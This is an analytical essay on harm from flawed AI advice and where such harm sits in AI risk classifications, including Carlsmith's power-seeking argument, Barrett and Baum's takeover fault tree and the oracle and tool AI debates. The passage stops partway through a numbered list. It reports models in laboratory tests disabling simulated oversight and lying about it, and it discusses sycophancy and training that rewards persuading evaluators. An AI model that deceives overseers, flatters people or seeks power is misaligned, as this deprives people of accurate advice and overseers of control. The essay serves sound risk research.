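# Harm through flawed AI advice and its place in classifications of AI risk

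## What is harm through AI advice, and how does it differ from a takeover?

Advice-mediated harm occurs when a person takes the decisive action in good faith because an AI's answer, recommendation or research result was wrong or misleading. The AI itself produces only words and figures. For example, a doctor might prescribe the wrong dose after consulting a chatbot, or a finance ministry might adopt a policy because an AI-written forecast left out a large debt.

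The best-known accounts of AI catastrophe describe a takeover rather than harm through advice. In a takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity against its will, by force, stealth or manipulation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI is a leading example. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes the conventional picture as one of abrupt, large-scale events caused by a highly advanced AI. She argues that it overlooks another pathway, in which smaller AI-related disruptions build up until society can no longer absorb a shock. Harm through advice could take either form, as one terrible decision or as many poor ones.

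The worst outcome in these debates is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The word "catastrophic" usually has a much lower threshold, which varies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about catastrophic outcomes, by which they meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). One piece of bad advice to a government could plausibly meet the Californian threshold, but showing that it could cause an existential catastrophe takes much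 more argument.

### The chain from question to harm

The route has five links:

1. Someone asks an AI a question whose answer will guide a consequential choice.
2. The answer contains a flaw.
3. Nobody notices the flaw in time.
4. A person with the power to act does so on the strength of the answer.
5. The action does harm, which people may or may not be able to undo.

Breaking any one link prevents the harm. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of people who use language models over long periods, reports a small real case. A chatbot told one participant to sterilise laboratory frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. The participant saw the problem, which broke the chain at the third link, and the frogs lived. Participants in the study distinguished such answers from routine failures, which only require some rework, because acting on a harmful answer has consequences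 that another prompt can't fix.

The third link is the least obvious of the five, since one might expect people to check more carefully when more is at stake. One reason they may not is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. A good track record can make this worse. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) groups roughly 250 ways in which an AI system's safeguards could fail into about 30 patterns. One of these is over-trust, where past performance makes the overseer so confident in the system that they stop scrutinising its outputs.

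*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) uses a small mathematical model to show that even a perfectly rational reader of AI advice may check less. A decision-maker has to choose whether to treat a patient who is in one of three states. Treatment is valuable in the severe state, mildly valuable in the low-risk state and harmful in the contraindicated state. Without AI, the decision-maker pays for diagnostic tests before choosing. With AI, the decision-maker receives a signal that identifies the severe state perfectly but cannot tell the other two apart. Whichever signal arrives, further tests no longer seem worth their cost, so the decision-maker orders none. The value of the resulting decisions, before subtracting the cost of tests, falls by about 17.6%. The savings on tests outweigh this loss for the decision-maker, who therefore has no private reason to resume testing. This is a constructed example,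 not a measurement of real doctors, but it shows that accurate advice can crowd out checking that would have improved the decision. Flawed advice can presumably also crowd out the checking that would have exposed the flaw.

### Where the flaw comes from

Some flaws are plain errors, which occur when the system lacks a fact, reasons badly or applies a pattern that does not fit the case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information, faulty code and misleading medical advice among the familiar kinds, and cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Most kinds of error have become less common as models have improved, but they persist on complex tasks.

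Other flaws come from training that rewards pleasing or convincing the user. Developers train models using people's judgements of their answers. Those judges can reward only what looks right to them, so their approval is a measurable proxy for the correctness that developers want, and training strengthens whatever raises approval. In one experiment cited in the same report, this sort of feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. One result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Another is slop, output that looks sound at first glance but isn't, and that is produced without intent to deceive. This source of error deserves particular attention because it can both cause mistakes and make them harder to notice. Judges mark down the mistakes they see, so those that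 remain tend to be the ones people miss. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* reports the AI safety researcher John Wentworth's view that the median path to doom runs through slop rather than scheming.

The third source of flawed advice is scheming, in which an AI deliberately deceives its overseers to pursue a hidden goal. Researchers have seen crude versions of this deception in the laboratory, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Of the three sources, only scheming requires an AI with aims of its own. A system with no goals beyond its task can still be mistaken, or have learned to give answers that only sound right.

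In the wide sense, misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues or produces and what its developers or users intend, and a flawed answer fits that description whatever its origin. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, uses a narrower definition. It classes harm as misalignment when the system knowingly causes it against the developer's intent, and as a mistake when the system did not know. Its example of misalignment is confident advice that stands up to human scrutiny although the AI knows it is incorrect. The paper uses "know" very loosely, to include an instinctive bias picked up in training. Some persuasive falsehoods would therefore count as misalignment and others as mistakes, depending on facts about the model's internals that the reader cannot see.

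### One crisis plan, changed a detail at a time

Suppose a new respiratory disease appears abroad, and a government asks an AI to draft its response. The AI returns an eighty-page plan, which assumes that infected people pass the disease on only once they have symptoms. That was true of an earlier disease but not of this one. Officials check what they know how to check, such as the budget, the legal powers and the number of hospital beds, and find no problems. The AI's earlier plans for floods and a heatwave also worked well, so the cabinet adopts this one, which screens travellers for fever, isolates the sick and leaves schools and offices open. By the time case counts reveal the error, the disease has reached every large city. The government can reverse the policy in a day, but many people have already died.

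All five links are present, and nobody meant any harm. People can act in good faith and still be careless. A cabinet that read only the summary would be negligent, but this would still count as harm through AI advice.

If the AI instead has an aim of its own, and writes the false assumption despite having worked out that the disease spreads silently, the flaw comes from deception. This is still not a takeover, because ministers made the decision and can withdraw the plan. It becomes a takeover if the plan also gives the AI something the government cannot take back, such as permanent command of emergency communications and supplies. Both labels then apply, because the AI gained control by giving advice. No definition will remove this overlap, since "advice-mediated" describes how a harm comes about and "takeover" describes who ends up in charge.

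*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it. AI can damage the information people use to steer a system, for instance by replacing a good source with a poor one. This is how the government lost control of the epidemic in the original story. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related distinction between active loss of control, where AI systems undermine oversight, and passive loss of control, where people rely so broadly on AI for decisions that their own control weakens. Harm through advice resembles the passive kind, but it requires a particular flawed answer and a particular human decision, and it can happen the first time anyone consults the system. The boundary becomes less clear if the cabinet signs every plan unread, because at some point it is no longer accurate to say that a person decided.

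The example becomes misuse if the AI is honest but the minister acts in bad faith. She knows that the disease spreads silently, wants it to reach an opposition stronghold before an election, and instructs the AI to write a plan that conceals this. Her instruction fits Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse, in which a user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Mixed cases exist here too. If a malicious official plants the false assumption and an unsuspecting cabinet adopts it, the case involves both malice and honest reliance, and it is sensible to guard against both.

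In an ordinary accident, the AI causes harm without a human decision in between. For example, the AI might operate the airport gates itself, apply its fever rule and let infected travellers through. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes accident risks as harms that arise when AI systems behave in unintended ways. Its typical case is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. In the advice case, people had to act on the flawed output before it caused harm, and any of them could have asked where the assumption came from. Their decision was an extra opportunity to prevent the harm, but also an extra step that could fail.

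If a human epidemiologist had written the same assumption, the result would be a familiar kind of policy failure, so a sceptic can fairly ask what difference the AI makes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that human professionals also make mistakes, but says that AI failures are novel, hard to predict and potentially very large in scale, and that users tend to trust confident-sounding output uncritically. In the case of the crisis plan, scale may matter most, because thirty governments might consult the same model in the same week.

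### What threat models and typologies are for

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular cause could lead to a particular harm. The crisis plan is a simplified example. A typology, or classification, sorts threat models into categories to help people decide what to do. Shah and colleagues group risks that call for similar countermeasures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, to find points where someone could intervene. Saeri and colleagues say the underlying reason to classify risks is that resources are finite. They cite an international risk management standard that advises ranking risks by likelihood and impact and allocating effort in proportion.

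Effort therefore tends to go to risks that have their own category. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international list meant to steer research, has a separate heading for assessing loss-of-control risk. AI companies that follow the EU's code of practice must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", as quoted in the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025). Honest errors in advice don't fit that description because they are not strategic. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, which could include bad advice, but they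 would have to identify it themselves.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more narrowly. Its definition covers a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The mistaken epidemic plan would not qualify, however many people it killed.

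*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) illustrates what happens to a neglected category. It works through a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for a company it calls RobotCorp. For the argument to hold, the probability of harms without human malice must be below 1 in 20,000. This allowance is split evenly between AI scheming and mistakes, at 1 in 40,000 each. The scheming branch is then divided into harm through the code that the AI writes and harm through its actions on the company's own systems. The mistakes branch is not developed further, and a note delegates it to a separate safety case outside the project. This is a legitimate way to divide the work, but it means that half of the allowance depends on an argument that someone else has to write.

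A classification can also split one path to harm across two categories. Harm through advice requires both a false answer and someone who trusts it, but the survey by Saeri and colleagues puts false or misleading information in one category and overreliance and unsafe use in another. The experts placed false information among the five most severe of 24 risks, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if current practices continue. Overreliance came 20th for severity but 8th when experts picked their top concerns. These figures cover each category separately, and the experts did not estimate the risk of the two combined.

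Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned in 2019 that sorting risks into accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before the harm and away from earlier steps. They cite the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car, which commentators first blamed on the vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers under commercial pressure had switched off the emergency brake.

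None of this proves that advice deserves its own category, since a classification can leave a category empty for good reason. Shah and colleagues leave AI mistakes out of their plan because, they argue, ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely where there is no adversary, and it should work about as well on AI mistakes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) accepts that people could lose control to an AI that does not seek power, but places that possibility outside its scope.

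The first question is whether the main classifications left out harm through AI advice. Counting headings will not settle this, because the classifications may cover it under another name, such as mistakes, misinformation, overreliance or passive loss of control. The second question is whether leaving it out, if they did, was an error. That depends on whether people act on wrong AI advice when the stakes are high, whether the resulting harm can be permanent, and whether a separate category would lead anyone to do different work. If routine checking catches nearly every serious flaw, leaving it out was a sound way to set priorities.

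## What do the classic takeover arguments count as the danger?

In the classic takeover arguments, the danger is an AI that seeks power over people and uses that power to stop them from correcting it. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources and influence because they help with almost any goal. It doesn't require malice or a desire for power for its own sake.

### Why power helps with almost any goal

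Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still be dangerous. In his view, any sufficiently advanced AI will tend to improve itself, protect its goals from change, protect itself from harm and acquire resources, unless its designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. A chess-playing AI, for example, would win more games if it had more computers, and it could not win any if someone switched it off.

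In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) built the argument from two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so an extremely intelligent AI might aim only to calculate the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five: surviving, keeping one's current goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

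Giving the AI a modest goal may not make it safe. An AI that only has to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, if it had no other use for them. A record of good behaviour would not prove that an AI is safe either. Bostrom imagines an AI that cooperates with people while cooperation yields more digits of pi, and destroys them once it expects that to yield more. The philosopher Gallow quotes Bostrom's 2014 book as calling existential catastrophe the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence.

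An OpenAI experiment gives some support to a weak version of the idea. As Carlsmith (2021) describes it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, two teams of AIs played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. Both teams learned to control objects even though neither was rewarded for doing so. But Carlsmith points out that nobody had tried to discourage this behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how hard that would be.

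Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the usefulness of power leads to catastrophe. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The takeover argument requires that AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish this. Carlsmith had replied to a similar objection that few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, so a lack of visible ambition may only show that power is hard to get.

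Part of Thorstad's evidence is a conversation with GPT-4o. He gave it the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is fairly weak evidence, since a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match its behaviour when it has a real opportunity.

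Harm through advice does not depend on how this dispute turns out, because an AI that never seeks power can still be mistaken.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned these ideas into an explicit argument with a probability for each step. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand with reasonable accuracy how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

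| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways, with effects on the scale of $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
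| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 5 lower the overall estimate most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a useful system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances, but he thinks it may be much easier to build one that doesn't seek power in the situations it will actually meet. On premise 5, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, and that people who had just lived through a disaster of that size might well organize an effective response.

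The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that break one of the premises, such as someone building a system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. When he tries low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and he describes his figures as unstable. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% without changing the figures for the individual premises. These totals, even with the extra point or two, cover only scenarios in which AI seeks power, not existential risk from AI in general.

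Carlsmith argues that people would deploy such a system because it would be extremely useful. He imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food for designing vaccines, clean energy technology and winning military strategies. In a pandemic, it would be very hard not to use their vaccine. People would rely on the chimpanzees more and more, and sooner or later some of them would get a chance to take power. An AI might pass every test before then, either because it was deceiving its testers or because the tests had never included the situation that triggered its bid for power.

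This story is largely about advice, since the chimpanzees begin by supplying designs and strategies that people carry out. But the danger Carlsmith draws from it is that the chimpanzees get free. He doesn't consider what would happen if the vaccine design were wrong.

### Barrett and Baum's pathway model

Five years earlier, Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, had mapped the takeover scenario as a fault tree. Engineers use these diagrams to work out which combinations of failures could cause an accident, for instance at a nuclear power plant. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on theirs because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain. Their scenario has five steps:

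1. People create a "seed" AI that can improve its own hardware or software.
2. The seed AI improves itself repeatedly, producing more and more intelligent successors.
3. This process results in one or more superintelligences.
4. A superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.
5. It uses this advantage to cause a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction.

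In this model, a catastrophe occurs only if six conditions all hold. Superintelligence through self-improvement must be possible, someone must build the seed AI, and attempts to contain it must fail. Human efforts to give the AI safe goals must also fail, the AI must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and it must not be deterred from acting.

One way to contain the AI is to build it as an Oracle, which only answers questions. Bostrom and two colleagues examined this idea in 2012. Barrett and Baum list it among the measures that could reduce the risk, since it limits how much the AI can affect the rest of the world. They don't treat it as foolproof, because a superintelligence might, for example, persuade or trick the people guarding it.

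### A sincere mistake about a soil bacterium

Suppose several agriculture ministries want to release a soil bacterium engineered to supply wheat with nitrogen. They ask an AI whether the bacterium will die out after each harvest. The AI reviews the literature, runs simulations and concludes that it will. The AI reports this honestly, but it is wrong, because the bacterium can survive in the roots of wild grasses, which the simulations left out. The ministries check the work, find no problem and release the bacterium on three continents, where it spreads and ruins harvests for years.

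The case has its best chance of fitting Carlsmith's argument if the AI is an APS system. It could be one even though it only answers questions, since he allows that such a system can count as an agent. Premises 1 and 2 then hold, because the system exists and the ministries had good reasons to want it. Premise 3, a general claim about how hard it is to build safe APS systems, may also hold, but this AI is not an example of the problem. Carlsmith discusses an AI that tries to make money on the stock market and misjudges a share price. He calls its behaviour unintended but not misaligned, because it had the right objective and pursued it badly. The same is true of an AI that tries to find out whether a bacterium will survive and gets the answer wrong.

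The case does not meet premise 4 because the AI did not seek power, although the lost harvests could easily cost more than a trillion dollars. Even if the bacterium ended agriculture for good and civilisation never recovered, which would be an existential catastrophe by Carlsmith's definition, the case would not count towards his 5% estimate.

The same holds if the fault lies in the AI's training. If the AI is sycophantic and says yes because the ministries were plainly hoping for it, its objective is flawed. Carlsmith would presumably call that answer misaligned, but the AI still isn't seeking power. His example is an AI that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. He accepts that this could do a lot of harm, but sees no threat to the entire future, because the AI doesn't try to gain more power or resist when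 people take the grid back.

Carlsmith's argument covers the bacterium case only if the AI gave the false answer to help it gain power, perhaps because it expected a food crisis to make governments hand over control of farming. His examples of power-seeking include deceiving people about the system's goals, making people more reliant on it and steering scientific research. Advice can therefore be a means of takeover in his argument, but the argument doesn't cover advice that is merely wrong.

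The case may fall outside Barrett and Baum's model from the start, since the AI that studied the bacterium need not be capable of improving itself. Even if the AI were a superintelligence that had come about through self-improvement, the model would exclude the case at step 4, because the AI never gains a decisive strategic advantage. Even if the wheat fails everywhere, containment succeeds in this model as long as the AI stays within its role of answering questions.

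A wrong research result can play a part earlier in both accounts. Barrett and Baum include "theory failure", where a flaw in the theory behind a safety method leaves the AI with dangerous goals. Carlsmith notes that people may deploy a dangerous system because they wrongly believe it is safe, owing to factors such as how much effort they put into finding out, the quality of their tools and deception by the AI. If developers relied in good faith on a flawed theory or a reassuring test result from another AI, this would be harm through advice. But in both accounts, the mistake matters because it leads to the release of an AI that goes on to take power.

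### One version of the worry

Carlsmith says in his opening lines that he will examine one version of the worry about AI, and that "it's not the only version". He adds that there are many other ways to be worried about AI, including about existential catastrophe, so it would be unfair to criticise him for leaving them out. Barrett and Baum also acknowledge that other AI scenarios could do great harm. They say they chose this one because scholars and the public had already given it considerable attention.

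That is a reasonable way to choose a paper's subject, but it could skew a field. If each author studies takeover because others have studied it, takeover will become the best-understood danger whether or not it is the largest. People would be wrong to treat the takeover argument as the whole case for concern. They might, for example, read Carlsmith's 5% as the total risk from AI, or conclude that an AI that doesn't seek power must be safe.

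Some readers clearly avoided this error. Thorstad calls power-seeking "one leading ground for concern", which implies that there are others. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah praised Carlsmith's report as an investigation of the "typical argument" for existential risk, but specified that he meant risk from AI systems "adversarially optimizing against humans". He put that risk at 3% to 4%. However, two careful readers don't represent a whole field, and attempts to survey the literature, such as DeepMind's 2022 review of threat models, are better evidence of what it left out.

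Another reason Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking is that an AI that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and won't try to keep that power when people move to stop it. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to "notice, contain, and correct the problem" before it became existential. He compares this to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

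This seems right about most bad advice. Once the wheat fails, the ministries can stop consulting the AI, and it won't resist. But the AI's own power is a poor guide to how much harm its advice can do, because its influence depends on who trusts it, and here the people who trusted it controlled farmland on three continents. Even if the AI accepts correction, the bacterium stays in the soil. Carlsmith notes in passing that pathogens and other things that copy themselves are closer than contamination to the adversary he has in mind, though they lack its intelligence. His reason for setting aside harm without power-seeking thus depends on people noticing the problem in time and still being able to reverse it, and neither is certain.

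### Critics who look at the people instead

In 2025 critics argued that the takeover arguments put too much weight on what the AI itself is trying to do. One criticism is that Carlsmith looks for all three of his properties in the AI, although people could supply the planning and strategic awareness, and the AI only the capability.

In the well-known paperclip maximiser thought experiment, an AI converts everything, including people, into paperclips. In the revised version, the AI is a superb optimiser with no strategy of its own. A person who wants power breaks the plan into steps for it, makes the strategic judgements, hides the operation and expands it. More realistically, an intelligence agency might own an AI that excels at hacking and manipulation but sets no goals of its own, while its officers decide when to strike and when to lie low. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear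 centrifuges, had no aims of its own either. If people supply the strategy, monitoring who has access to powerful systems and what they do with them becomes important, along with examining the systems' objectives.

This is a good objection to the idea that only an AI with its own plans can be catastrophic. But it mostly moves the power-seeking from the machine to a person. The would-be ruler and the intelligence officers know what they are using the AI for, and they want the result. The agriculture ministries also made the decision themselves, but they wanted bigger harvests, and no search for people with dangerous ambitions would have found them. One could extend the argument to institutions that fail without malice, such as the ministries. It would then have to explain how such failures become existential, because the examples above explain this by a human's pursuit of power.

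Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, comes closer to including the ministries. He argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, whether humans or out-of-control machines wield it. A deep understanding of nature leads to both benefits and weapons, as quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and the nuclear bomb. That knowledge may include what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology capable of ending humanity or killing most of it. A superintelligence might quickly make discoveries that would otherwise take centuries.

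Nielsen considers the emphasis on rogue AI a mistake for two reasons. People who find a rogue AI implausible dismiss existential risk altogether. Those who take the idea seriously often work on alignment, which he thinks makes superintelligence easier to commercialise without making the world less vulnerable to its discoveries.

Nielsen emphatically denies that he means only misuse, although his main scenario, in which a doomsday cultist asks a superintelligence for a deadly virus, sounds like plain misuse. Some of his other examples support him. In the 2000s, scientists accidentally engineered a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. Curiosity also drove the early work on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Many of the scientists involved later abandoned the work and published a warning in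 *Science*.

These scientists meant well, and nobody had misled them. In Nielsen's argument, the knowledge is dangerous because it is true and it works. An AI that makes mistakes is less of a threat, since a faulty recipe for a virus probably won't produce one. He mentions that current models still hallucinate, but he expects this limitation to shrink as they become more capable. For the ministries, the AI's mistake was the entire problem. The safeguards also differ. Controls on biological synthesis equipment might stop someone from making a virus, but they would not reveal that a reassuring study was wrong.

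The two dangers could also combine. The mirror-life researchers stopped because they came to understand the risk. If a trusted AI had confidently and wrongly told them that ordinary immune defences would cope, they might have carried on in good faith. The technology would be dangerous for the reasons Nielsen gives, and decent people would be pursuing it because of bad advice.

Nielsen's essay includes a historical case of bad advice from a human adviser. Admiral William Leahy told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, adding "I speak as an expert in explosives". Nielsen tells the story to show how badly a new technology can surprise experts. Leahy was also a well-meaning adviser who was wrong about something extremely important, although the project went ahead anyway.

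## Did the debate over question-answering AI already cover flawed advice?

The debate raised the problem of flawed advice but developed it very little. From about 2008, researchers argued over whether an AI that only answered questions would be safe. Several noticed that people might act on a plan they could not check, which is the best evidence against the charge that the field ignored harm through advice. But most of the discussion that followed was about whether the AI would exploit its readers' ignorance, and much less was about what would happen if the AI were simply wrong.

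### Bostrom's four types

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divides advanced AIs into four types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own, perhaps in pursuit of long-range goals. A tool is a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", as a participant quotes him in *Superintelligence 16* (2014), a session of an online reading group on the book.

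Someone still has to read an oracle's answer and decide whether to act on it. Grace (2014) reports in *Superintelligence 15* Bostrom's concern that people might misuse an oracle even if it works as intended. *From Superinelligence*, a reader's notes on the chapter, adds that an oracle offers "limited protection against foolish use by operator". Neither concern quite fits the agriculture ministries that released the soil bacterium, since they were neither malicious nor foolish.

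Bostrom does consider oracles that people can't trust, and the notes list two remedies. People could ask only for answers that are hard to find but easy to verify, such as the factors of a very large number, which may take years to find but which anyone with a computer can multiply together to check. People could also put the same question to several oracles and compare the answers. These are good defences against lies and random slips, but they would have helped the ministries less. No quick calculation shows whether a bacterium will survive in the wild, and several AIs that had learned from the same literature might all have left out the wild grasses. The notes also mention an oracle that refuses to answer if it predicts that the answer would lead to disaster, but in the ministries' case the mistake was in the prediction itself.

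A genie might follow the words of a command but miss the intention behind it. One safeguard is a preview, in which the genie describes what it will do before doing it. This puts the person in much the same position as someone reading advice. Grace doubts that a preview would help if the genie had misunderstood what people value. The future is too complicated to describe in full, so the genie would have to choose what to mention. If it didn't know it was wrong about people's values, it wouldn't suspect that they might see a problem, and it would leave out the details that mattered. Because Grace's genie isn't hiding anything, this is one of the clearest accounts of honest error in the debate, though it takes up only one paragraph of her notes.

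A sovereign doesn't wait for approval at each step, so its makers have to get it right the first time. But according to the notes, it might guard against foolish human decisions once it is running. Bostrom thinks it is less obvious than it seems which type is safest, partly because the other types can depend heavily on one person.

His different objection to tools is that hard problems require a powerful internal search for solutions, and a strong enough search may start to behave like an agent with a goal. The designers would have taken no precautions against this, because they thought they were building something passive. Yudkowsky had made a related argument in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He argued that answering questions can't be separated from pursuing goals, because an AI answering a hard question has to pick one good answer out of a vast number of possible ones, which means deciding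 what to find out and how to think. If this is right, a tool's plan may come from a system with an aim that nobody gave it. The argument doesn't address mistakes made by a tool that has no such aim.

### Muehlhauser's taxonomy of oracles

The wiki page *Oracle AI* summarises a finer classification that Luke Muehlhauser published in March 2012, when he ran the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Muehlhauser separates "true" oracles, which have the goal of answering questions, from systems that have no goals and are more like very powerful calculators.

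The trouble with a true oracle is that people may state its goal badly. If it scores well by answering correctly, for instance, it might trick people into asking easier questions. The systems without goals come in three kinds:

- **Advisors** answer the question "What ought we to do?" To do this well, an advisor would need a complete account of human values, which nobody has written.
- **Question-answerers** respond to any question. If one can say what people ought to do, it is an advisor. If it can't, Muehlhauser argues, many of the actions it recommends will be unsafe, because it has no way to tell which results people would regard as harmful.
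- **Predictors** estimate the probability of future events.

The argument about question-answerers comes very close to describing harm through advice. The system has no aims, and its plan may do exactly what the person asked for. The person gets no warning of a side effect that the system didn't recognise as bad. But Muehlhauser uses the argument to show that a safe oracle may be as hard to build as a safe agent. He doesn't ask who would act on the plan or whether anyone would catch the problem.

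Predictors raise a stranger problem, because a forecast can change the outcome it describes. Suppose a predictor announces the probability that a bank will fail this month. The forecast is accurate if it matches the actual probability once depositors have heard it. Suppose depositors stay calm at any forecast below 30%, and the bank then has a 2% chance of failing. At 30% or above, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance becomes 95%. Forecasts of 2% and 95% are then both accurate, and if a predictor is designed only for accuracy, nothing in its design favors the harmless one.

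Muehlhauser concludes that a powerful predictor would behave as though it had the goal of making the world match its forecasts. Some of his readers disagreed, and one suggested that a predictor could report that the answer depended too much on what it said. Whoever is right, the depositors in this example act in good faith and the bank fails as a result. The forecast is correct, but it counts as flawed advice because it misleadingly presents a failure that it caused as a fact about the bank.

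### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Muehlhauser's organisation in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). One of his complaints, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces, was that the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. His argument runs roughly as follows:

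1. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.
2. Most software works out the best action in one step and carries it out in another. Programmers can replace the second step with an instruction to explain the action, its likely effects and the alternatives.
3. A program with that instruction isn't trying to bring anything about, so there is no reason to expect it to deceive the user.
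4. An advanced AI that worked this way could be extremely useful and far safer than one that acted for itself.

In making the third point, Karnofsky accepts that a tool may "misinterpret" a question and rank the wrong option first. He doesn't discuss what happens if the user then chooses that option. A wrong answer from Google Maps usually matters little, because a driver who reaches a closed road can turn round. But Karnofsky also suggests asking a tool AI how to make AI agents safe. A wrong answer to that question could be much more serious, and the people asking would presumably struggle to spot it.

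A participant in *Superintelligence 16* imagined a route planner that reduces congestion by giving drivers different routes, and that learns from the results. If its designers forget to count drivers who never arrive as failures, it might learn to favour roads with more accidents. It wouldn't be deceiving anyone, but drivers wouldn't notice the problem because each would see an ordinary route, with no sign of how the planner had chosen it.

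### What Yudkowsky and Armstrong said about the reader

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, spends much of his response arguing that a tool AI would need the same kind of safety research as an agent. But he also describes the position of a person who receives a plan:

1. On a hard problem, an AI can't examine every possible plan. Even with the Rubik's Cube, where a program can work out exactly what each move does, it took mathematicians about 30 years to get a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. The AI will therefore offer a plan that its particular method of searching happened to find, and not necessarily the best one.
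2. The AI then has to explain the plan. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and someone asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't work out for themselves whether the protein will fold as predicted.
3. After a dozen answers like this, which they have to take on faith, people will demand plans they can understand.
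4. To meet that demand, the AI has to choose explanations by their effect on the reader, and every simple rule for choosing seems to go wrong. If the rule rewards good outcomes, the AI might tell a useful lie. If it rewards accurate beliefs, the AI might tell a patient that death is certain, and the patient's despair might then make it so.

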